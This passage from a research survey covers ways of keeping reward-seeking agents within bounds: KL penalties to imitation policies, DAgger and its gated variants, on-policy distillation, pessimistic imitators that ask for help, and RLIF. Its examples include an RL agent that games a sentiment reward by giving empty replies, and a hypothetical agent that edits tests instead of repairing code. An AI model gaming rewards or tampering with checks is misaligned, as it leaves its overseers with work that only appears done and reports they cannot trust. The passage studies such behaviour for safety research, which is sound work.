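They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs as insufficiently optimised because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. This is reasonable if the question is what a well-trained agent can do within 10 nats, but it means we can't estimate from the remaining runs how often training would produce such an agent.

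Besides giving empty replies, the 20-nat agents switched from double to single line spacing, which used some KL once and then made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat agents had too little KL budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, though they used almost all of it trying. For the longer conversations described earlier, the researchers trained the agents for another 3 million steps with a limit of 512 tokens.

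GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives how often it preferred the agent named first, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

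The reference won 88.7 per cent of its comparisons with the 20-nat agents. The interval widths imply about 300 comparisons each, but those transcripts came from only three trained agents per budget, so the intervals understate how much the results might vary between training runs. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, but that matters less here because a teacher who never speaks is obviously a poor one.

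### Which parts of the argument the experiment supports

The experiment clearly supports the claim that RL can find an unlikely pattern in a language model and make it the agent's usual behaviour. There is weaker evidence that Mixtral gives silence more probability than people would. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, an agent that is always silent stays within 10 nats only if the reference is silent at least once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations collected for training would include a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

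This is a guess about the data, and it works best for an agent that is silent in nearly every conversation. If the agent were silent in only half of them, a human rate of 1 in 22,026 would imply a divergence of at least 4.3 nats, well inside the budget. The 20-nat agents were silent more reliably, but their budget allows any behaviour that people show more than once in about 485 million conversations. An agent regularised directly to real teachers might also have been able to stay silent within its budget. The experiment didn't test such an agent, so it can't separate the effect of imitation from that of a large budget and a bad reward.

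Mixtral predicted more silence once the teacher had been silent for a while, and that prediction may have been right. Real text contains many repeated patterns, so a written conversation in which one side has been silent ten times probably continues that way. If so, staying silent has a low KL because the prediction is accurate, and any error in predicting the demonstrators must lie in the opening exchanges, where the agent used most of its budget. The agent also created the unusual situation itself, with no outside event to prompt the switch, whereas the policy in the theorem starts to maximise reward after an unprecedented event.

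Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test the premise that nearly optimal policies are simple. In the theorem, the optimal policy has a short description because "search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short program, however elaborate the resulting actions are. Silence is probably close to optimal for the sentiment reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. Showing that an agent can switch to silence with only a small regularisation penalty therefore does not show that it can do the same with a complicated plan for gaining control of its reward. The researchers say that today's reference models and RL methods are too weak to test whether it can.

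Other researchers have met the trade-off that made a fixed penalty hard for Cohen and colleagues to tune. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), larger values of β kept a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised posts nearer to the reference but reduced exploration. The paper attributes this to the penalty controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *ARMOR* (2026) likewise concludes, from experiments with a mathematics model, that a very strong penalty discourages all departures from the reference alike. Neither experiment tests the theorem about imitation.

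### From ideal predictors to neural networks

Solomonoff induction considers every program, which no real computer can do. A trained network has a single set of weights and keeps no list of candidate models. Its training doesn't guarantee that programs that wait and then misbehave get a 2^(−Δ) share of the probability. In a situation absent from its training, the network might wrongly predict with certainty that the programmer will repair the code, which would leave an agent less room to misbehave than the theorem does. Its predictions there might also be so unreliable that they leave the agent much more room.

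Cohen and colleagues offer two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. Language models learn by minimising KL(data||model), which is also the right objective from a Bayesian point of view. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has also argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent work on this simplicity bias but still treats the link as a possibility. If the approximation improves as models do, the theorem will describe future reference policies better than current ones, and more accurate imitation would not remove the problem. But even a strong bias towards simple functions wouldn't establish the lower bound that the proof needs. One could test for it by measuring how much probability successive models give to simple, clearly inhuman behaviour in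 unfamiliar settings.

Ebtekar and Cohen use the same reasoning to make an agent more cautious. Their theoretical agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, a very large loss. After a simple unprecedented event E, a short program under which every later reward is −L remains consistent with the agent's observations, so the agent's expected value drops and a trusted mentor takes over. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent's own optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor has done so. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, this means an L of about a million times 2^C. This agent is not computable either, and the paper reports no experiments with it.

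On LessWrong, an online forum, some readers of Cohen and colleagues questioned whether imitation is the right standard. One commenter objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, because if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. Someone replied that rewards extrapolate further, because we can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if we wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and expect an agent that avoids radically inhuman behaviour to be decently superhuman at best.

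Another commenter compared the silent teacher with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them badly wrong, and suggested applying KL penalties at several scales, for instance to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. If both penalties used the same reference, the summaries couldn't diverge more than the full texts, because merging outcomes never raises a KL divergence. A limit on summaries would therefore make a difference only if it were tighter than the limit on the full text, but it might still be worth having. In another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suspected that the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. This is only an intuition, but it is consistent with the teacher experiment, where most of the change in behaviour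 came from a few early tokens.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator used as the reference policy with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is too uncertain to act.

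## How does DAgger use an expert to correct an imitator?

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the best-known method in robotics for letting an imitator ask for help. The learner acts, and an expert then labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. There is no reward to maximise. The labels are meant to teach the learner what to do in situations that the original demonstrations didn't cover. Developers of language models now use a closely related method, with a stronger model in place of the human expert.

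### Why a clone drifts

A clone learns from the states the demonstrator visited, but once it acts alone, its own choices determine which states it visits. One mistake can take it to a state not covered by its examples, where further mistakes are more likely.

Suppose the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps. The bound that Ross and colleagues give for cloning is

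J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake could happen, and the other from the number of later steps it could spoil. This quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

In the running example, the clone edits the tests with probability 0.0001 in the familiar state. Suppose that after its first edit, it reaches only states the programmer never visited, where the counting formula gives edits a probability of one half. The clone then makes about 0.26 edits on average in an episode of 100 decisions, and about 24 in an episode of 1,000, for which the upper bound is 100. If it had stayed in the familiar state throughout, it would have made 0.1 edits on average in 1,000 decisions.

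The bound treats ε as fixed, which can make cloning look worse than it is, because longer demonstrations also contain more examples. The programmer's 9,998 recorded repairs amount to about ten episodes of 1,000 decisions. Ten episodes of 10,000 decisions would reduce ε to about 0.00001, and a clone trained on them would make about 242 edits in a 10,000-decision episode, compared with about 1,840 if ε stayed at 0.0001.

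Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general result of this kind. It assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the learner applies one rule at every step, and that the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates. Cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for language models, then falls short of the expert by an amount of order

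T ln|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The shortfall grows in proportion to T, and without further assumptions no method that queries the expert can improve on it. Quadratic growth returns if each step needs its own rule, and it can return if the expert acts randomly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall per unit of available reward did not grow with the length of the episode. Foster and colleagues still think that expert queries help in practice, for reasons that current theory describes too coarsely.

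### Labelling the learner's own states

DAgger collects its data in rounds:

1. The expert acts alone for some episodes, and the learner trains on the recorded actions.
2. The learner acts. In the general version, the expert chooses each action with probability β and the learner chooses it otherwise, with β shrinking from round to round.
3. The expert labels every state visited in step 2 with the action it would have taken.
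4. The trainer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the learner on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the trainer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the running example, the learner eventually edits the tests, and the programmer labels the state that follows with "repair the code". Under the counting formula, one such label lowers the probability of editing the tests again in that state from 1/2 to 1/3, and 98 labels lower it to 1/100.

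Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more demonstrations, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

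The same problem appeared in a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions, and later learners jumped free. The best version of DAgger travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long.

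### What the guarantee covers

Let u be the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the learner itself visits, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The proof starts with the expert choosing every action in the episode, then switches to the learner one step at a time. Each switch adds at most u times the probability that the expert and the learner disagree at that step, so all T switches together add at most uTε.

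With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u is 1, compared with 100 under the cloning bound. An edit to the tests is an example where u is 1, because a programmer who takes over makes no further edits. But if the learner deletes data that nobody can restore, and the loss adds to the cost at every later step, u can be close to T. The guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

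DAgger's main theorem guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the sequence has an expected cost of at most J(expert) + uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average loss that any single candidate policy could achieve on the states visited across all the rounds.

That ε may not be small, because the learner may be unable to represent what the expert does in so many different states. The theorem also assumes unlimited episodes in each round and a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary deep networks. With only a few episodes per round, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with u²T², although the game experiments needed no more than 20. The expert also has to know what it would do in any state the learner reaches.

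The added constant doesn't grow with T, but it could still exceed a constraint's ceiling of one edit per 1,000 decisions. The theorem bounds average cost, so it can't establish that the learner never takes a forbidden action.

DAgger also offers no protection while it gathers data. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger* that plain DAgger carries out the learner's choice with probability 1 − β even when that choice is highly unsafe. The racing game put a fallen kart back on the track, which isn't possible with a real car.

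### Deciding who acts

Several variants of DAgger replace the random choice between learner and expert with a rule, often called a gate. The variants differ mainly in what the gate measures.

SafeDAgger lets the learner act only if its action would be within a fixed distance of the expert's. Checking this directly would require asking the expert at every step, so SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the two actions would differ by more than that distance. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds, a high one for calling in the expert and a lower one for returning control to the learner, which prevents rapid switching.

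Menda and colleagues argue that no single limit on the distance between the learner's action and the expert's suits every state, because a small steering error is harmless on an open road but not beside a wall. EnsembleDAgger therefore trains several networks on the same data and lets the learner act only if their average action is close to the expert's and the variance among them is low. The networks tend to agree in states like those in the data and to disagree elsewhere, so high variance indicates an unfamiliar state. This makes the learner safer only if the expert usually stays far from danger. If the expert has to drive close to a wall to complete the task, a familiar state may also be dangerous.

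The researchers tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance. They counted a failure whenever the pendulum reached a state from which even the expert could not recover it. With the doubt rule alone, there were no failures in 30 repetitions of six rounds. If the 180 episodes are independent, this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. With the distance rule alone, there were failures at both thresholds tested. Lowering the threshold reduced them but also slowed learning. In some dangerous states, the learner's action happened to match the expert's, so the distance rule let the learner carry on.

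This experiment didn't measure failures under the combined rule. On a simulated running robot with no defined failures, the combined rule gave the learner and expert together a better score than either condition alone, which the researchers took as a sign of safety. The gate did not reduce the number of labels, because the expert labelled every state visited, up to 100 per round, under every rule.

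In HG-DAgger, a person watches the learner and takes over when it seems to be getting into trouble. Menda and colleagues report that its developers tested it on a real vehicle and also found a way to calibrate EnsembleDAgger's thresholds. A person can notice dangers that no variance estimate would detect, but must pay attention throughout and react in time.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses only the state, not the learner's action, to decide when the expert should take over. Before training, it runs the expert many times and builds a "reach-tube", a series of ellipsoids, one per time step, meant to contain the expert's states with a chosen confidence (80 per cent in the experiments). The expert takes over when the state is too far from the centre of the current ellipsoid, and hands back control when the state is close enough again. The learner can therefore act differently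 from the expert as long as it stays near a path the expert might have taken. The method requires knowing which time step of the tube to compare with the current state. It also needs a well-sized tube, because it reduces to cloning if the tube is too narrow, and the learner stops improving early if the tube is too wide.

The researchers counted how often control switched between the expert and the learner before the learner could do each simulated task alone. The paper contains two tables of these counts with nearly identical captions but different numbers. Below, the first figure in each cell comes from the main text and the second from the appendix.

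| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 242 / 172 | 220 / 235 | 187 / 10 |
| Half-cheetah | 536 / 316 | 109 / 66 | 84 / 31 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,426 / 94 | 284 / 155 | 32 / 0 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 / 118 | 0 / 188 | 0 / 0 |

TubeDAgger has the lowest or joint lowest count in every row, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which table is right. Another table lists totals of between 0 and 3.5 expert actions, which can't be plain counts, since every takeover involves at least one expert action, so we can't tell how many queries each method needed. Lemmel and colleagues report no failure rates for these tasks. They say performance held up, though on the half-cheetah task TubeDAgger's learner scored 9,135, while EnsembleDAgger's scored 10,790.

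A gate that prevents constraint violations also prevents the learner from being taught how to recover from them. In the running example, a perfect distance gate would block every edit to the tests, because the programmer would never make one. The learner would then never reach the states that follow an edit, so the programmer would never label them. If the learner edited the tests once after the programmer had left, it would know no better than the original clone what to do next. Menda and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with the pendulum, where the distance rule kept the learner so close to the expert's path that it learned little more than it would have from plain demonstrations.

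### A teacher model in place of the human

Labelling every token that a language model writes would take a person far too long, but a second model can do it cheaply. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores each token. "On-policy" means that the text comes from the student itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by an AI company, credits DAgger as an inspiration. The score for a sampled token is

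ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability),

where both models see the same preceding text. Averaged over the student's choices, this is −KL(student||teacher) for that token.

If a student edits the tests 1 per cent of the time and its teacher does so 0.01 per cent of the time, an edit scores −4.6 and a repair scores about +0.01. The method is a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference policy and no other reward, so the best policy is the teacher itself, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) also observes. Thinking Machines notes that code for KL-penalised RL needs only a one-line change to run this method.

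DAgger's expert supplies the action it would have taken, whereas the teacher in on-policy distillation usually rates only the token the student chose. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the most common version, along with one that needs more computation because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token. The difference matters for rare actions, because a student that edits the tests once in 10,000 decisions seldom samples an edit, and so seldom gets direct feedback on one from the common version. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The teacher supplies its own response at each turn, and the student trains on those responses. The two either share control turn by turn, or the teacher finishes what the student began.

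The main attraction of on-policy distillation is that it takes less computation. Thinking Machines quotes results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, for a student that initially scored 55.0 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. RL raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800. In the company's own experiment, on-policy distillation took a model with 8 billion parameters from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that reaching 70 per cent by training on more of a teacher's written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

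Thinking Machines also calls the score "unhackable", because a low KL always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true, but the teacher's probability for each token depends on everything the student has already written. In the company's example, the student misreads a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The score penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from them. Cohen and colleagues' silent agent likewise kept its penalty low because its behaviour was likely given what it had already done.

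Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* that the standard method also makes only small corrections to tokens the student is confident about. It changes a token's score inside the network in proportion to one minus the token's probability. If the teacher edits the tests 0.01 per cent of the time, a student that edits them 99 per cent of the time gets a correction about 46 times smaller for each sampled edit than a student that edits them half the time. The student is therefore slow to unlearn an established bad habit. Their alternative directly compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token.

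#### When the student is an agent

Compounding error ought to be worst in long tasks with tools, where the student can reach states that are unfamiliar to the teacher too. Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this explanation in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, using three text-based simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They found the points where an untrained 4-billion-parameter student differed most from its 9-billion-parameter teacher, then had the teacher take over from each point eight times.

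The teacher finished the household tasks 44.2 per cent of the time from these states, against 39.9 per cent for the student. For shopping, the figures were 10.2 and 6.1 per cent, and for science they were 27.5 and 18.6 per cent. The teacher could evidently still complete some tasks from these states, though its success rate in shopping was low. Yet students trained on its scores ran out of turns in about a third of household and science episodes and more than half of shopping episodes.

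Zhao and Yu blame the way the teacher scores. One more search looks reasonable on its own, and the teacher scores it without seeing that the episode will run out of turns. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) also calls token-level distillation myopic, because it matches the student to the teacher separately after each stretch of text. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) similarly objects to using DAgger with agents. It argues that DAgger needs an expert who can judge each state immediately and reliably, but many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, and a teacher model makes mistakes.

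To repair the scores, Zhao and Yu gave the teacher one of its own successful takeovers as input while it scored the student's text, then trained a copy of the teacher to produce the same scores without that input. With the repaired teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student succeeded on 81.9 per cent of household tasks, compared with 65.8 per cent under ordinary distillation. On shopping tasks, it succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck, but the repaired teacher produced better results in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and task.

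These experiments measure how well the student performs, but whether it follows a constraint depends more on what the teacher does. The teacher can be an earlier version of the student, so distillation can return the student to an old reference policy. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on company documents mixed with chat data, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 per cent. Distilling from the original model on general chat prompts raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. Distillation would restore a prohibition only to the extent that the original model followed it.

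## Can expert queries keep a reward-seeking agent within bounds?

A DAgger learner is trained only to match its expert, but an agent that also maximises reward will exploit any uncertainty in its reference policy. Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference, which in theory removes this weakness by asking the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. But nobody knows how to compute such a policy for realistic models, and the methods that do run on real robots have much weaker guarantees.

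### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Like the Bayesian imitator described earlier, the pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator. At each step, it does three things:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
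2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

The designers choose α, and the imitator keeps more models when α is smaller. Suppose there are three possible actions and two models, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator keeps both models if α is 0.3 or less.

| | Left | Right | Forbidden | Ask |
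|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Model B (weight 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Bayesian mixture | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The Bayesian mixture assigns the forbidden action a probability of 0.03, so an agent regularised toward it could take that action every time at a KL divergence of ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats. If the reference were the pessimistic imitator, which assigns the action zero probability, the agent could never take it within a finite KL budget.

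The demonstrator might still take that action. If model B is correct, the demonstrator takes it in 10 per cent of the decisions handed over, which is 3 per cent of all decisions. The decisions the imitator makes itself do not add to that figure.

In the running example, suppose the test runner crashes for the first time. One kept model predicts that the programmer will repair the code, and another predicts that the programmer will edit the tests. No action has a positive probability under both, so the imitator always asks. If the programmer repairs the code, the second model's weight drops to zero. If α had been large enough to exclude the second model from the start, the imitator would have repaired the code without asking. The imitator gives test edits zero probability in both cases, because one kept model is enough to rule them out.

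### Why the budget now covers the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent π within b nats of the pessimistic imitator ν is also within b nats of the demonstrator μ, provided the true model of the demonstrator is always among the models the imitator keeps.

At every step, ν(action) ≤ μ(action), because ν is the minimum over a set that includes μ.

Multiplying over steps, ν gives any sequence of actions at most the probability that μ gives it. So ln(π/ν) ≥ ln(π/μ) for every sequence.

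Averaging over the agent's behaviour, KL(π||ν) ≥ KL(π||μ). If the first is at most b, so is the second.

The argument fails at its first line for the Bayesian mixture. If model A is correct, the demonstrator never takes the forbidden action, but the mixture assigns that action a probability of 0.03.

The true model stays in the kept set with high probability if α is small, because the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w, where w is the model's initial weight. This bound holds because the expected value of 1 divided by the true model's weight never rises, so the weight seldom falls far. With α = 0.01, the imitator in the table has at most a 1.4 per cent chance of ever dropping model A if A is correct. If it did drop A, only model B would remain, and the imitator would then take the forbidden action 10 per cent of the time and never ask again.

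Even when the true model stays in the set, the guarantee fully rules out only actions the demonstrator never takes. An agent cannot edit the tests under any finite budget if the programmer never does, but if the programmer occasionally edits them, a large enough budget lets the agent edit them every time.

The theorem also makes it harder for the agent to act alone. In the table, the imitator's probabilities for the three actions add up to 0.7, so an agent that never asks has a KL of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, at every such decision. A lifetime budget of 10 nats is enough for 28 such decisions. After the test runner crashes, no budget is enough for even one. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and say it should ideally ask for help whenever it declines. They summarise the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

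### How often does it ask?

If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of questions can still grow for ever. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking after that.

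The bound is also extremely loose. With model A correct and α = 0.01, it would allow the imitator in the table to ask the expert on 30 per cent of its first 5 billion or so decisions, but model B should drop out after about 15 answers, which takes about 50 decisions. The researchers call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

They also simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models. A client quit if the recommendations clearly didn't fit their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4 per cent of recommendations.

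Another theorem in the paper limits how likely a bad event can become when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. If the event is impossible under the demonstrator, it stays impossible as long as the imitator keeps the true model. For rare events, the bound is too weak to use. With the numbers in the table, it is uninformative even for a single decision unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻²²⁵. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound for one decision. The imitator takes an action on its own with at most the demonstrator's probability p, and it hands the decision to the demonstrator with probability θ, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p, or no more than double p. The hard part is showing that small differences don't build up over a long run.

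These results need no resets and cover environments and demonstrators that change over time. But they assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, which the researchers concede is often infeasible. They also require α to be well below w, and nobody knows w in advance. Collecting demonstrations before the imitator starts to act helps, because it usually raises the true model's weight.

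The biggest obstacle is computation, because the imitator has to weigh every candidate program. Cohen and colleagues call finding a tractable approximation an open question, and have therefore not tested the imitator as a reference policy. An ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all plausible accounts of the demonstrator. An ensemble of language models would also never give an action a probability of exactly zero. If the lowest probability any of the models gave to editing the tests were 10⁻⁷, an agent with a budget of about 16 nats could still edit them every time.

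### Asking before a mistake that nobody can undo

A different approach replaces the list of programs with a measure of how similar two situations are. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do but must avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, from the first step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

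The paper first shows that the task is impossible in general. For any algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and sets which action is safe in each by a coin toss. In a section where the agent has never asked, it can only guess. For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If a wrong guess has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

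The positive result rests on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor recommended an action in a similar state, taking it in the current state can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then combines two rules:

- It follows a candidate policy picked at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor, and asks occasional random questions to keep the weights up to date.
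- If the proposed action is one that the mentor has never recommended in a nearby state, it asks.

The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the loss from each one. Over T steps with states described by n numbers, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

A strict prohibition can violate local generalisation. If the programmer would edit the tests in one repository but must never do so in an almost identical one, applying the answer from the first to the second is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues show that if any departure from the mentor's choice is catastrophic, the guarantee is impossible even for simple policy classes and well-spread inputs. The agent's measure of similarity must therefore separate states that call for different actions.

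Their model leaves out rewards and the effect of actions on later states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds both. Earlier theory often compared an agent's actions with the best ones available in the states it had already reached. By that standard, an agent that enters a permanently bad state and then does as well as it can there has performed perfectly. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. With no resets and a potentially infinite number of states, its algorithm keeps both total regret and the number of questions over T steps to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average of each per step goes to zero as T grows. The next table gives the resulting number of questions in a million steps, with all constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, so only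 the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Questions, 2024 result | Questions, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, these rates are barely better than asking every time, and suggest that starting with a set of demonstrations could improve them a lot. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it needs to compute distances between states perfectly. That is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which doesn't exist.

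The agent never sees its reward, so the regret bound applies to any reward function we choose, including one that encodes a constraint. If each decision earns 1 unless the agent edits the tests, and the mentor never edits them, the bound limits the expected number of edits. With n = 1 and constants of 1, it guarantees an expected average below 0.001 edits per decision only after about a trillion decisions. The total may keep growing, so the bound doesn't rule out further edits.

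An agent that never sees its reward can't exploit errors in that reward, but it also can't use the reward to outperform its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which an agent that uses its reward can outperform the mentor and approach optimal reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

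### Robots that learn from interventions

In robotics, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses RL to train an agent to avoid human intervention. An expert watches the agent and takes over when it seems to be going wrong. The action just before an intervention receives a reward of −1 and every other action receives 0, with no other reward.

People can often recognise a mistake without knowing the best way to correct it. When a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the braking shows that something went wrong. The car should learn to avoid such situations, not just to copy the braking.

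A theorem in the paper states this more precisely. Let V* be the best achievable value, V_exp the value of the policy the expert follows after taking over, and V_ref the value of the policy behind the expert's judgement of when to intervene. The learned policy's shortfall is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where δ is how much worse than the expert's own choice an action must look before the expert steps in, ε measures how often the learner departs from those policies, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the first term is just V* − V_exp. An expert with good judgement but poor control can therefore train an agent that outperforms the expert.

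Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with experts of varying skill. The table shows final scores, with 100 representing a reference expert's performance. "Informed" experts based their interventions on a value function, which they followed 95 per cent of the time. "Random" experts intervened regardless of what the agent was doing. HG-DAgger trains the agent to imitate the expert's takeovers.

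| Task (expert's own score) | RLIF, informed | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen rotation (90) | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen rotation (10) | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker (110) | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker (20) | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper (110) | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper (15) | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's advantage is largest when the expert is weak. With a strong expert, imitation can be just as good. A version of HG-DAgger with very frequent random interventions scored 113 on the walker task. On the hopper task, RLIF did fairly well even with random interventions from a weak expert, so well-timed interventions can't fully explain its success there.

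These experts were weak only at acting. The value function that decided when they intervened could be much better than their control, and the agent's performance fell when the researchers made that function less accurate. A person who can neither do a task nor tell when it is going wrong would be much less useful.

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and reached a 100 per cent success rate within six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets. It reached 95 per cent in seven rounds at unfolding a cloth. In the simulated pen task, the intervention rate fell as the success rate rose.

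Success rates and falling intervention rates are good evidence that the agent learned the task, but they don't show how often it did something forbidden while learning. The agent learns from the penalty only after it has acted badly enough for someone to step in. That may be acceptable when the error is a misaligned peg, but if a single violation is unacceptable, the expert has to stop the action before it takes effect. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future work.

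### When the expert errs, tires or cannot judge

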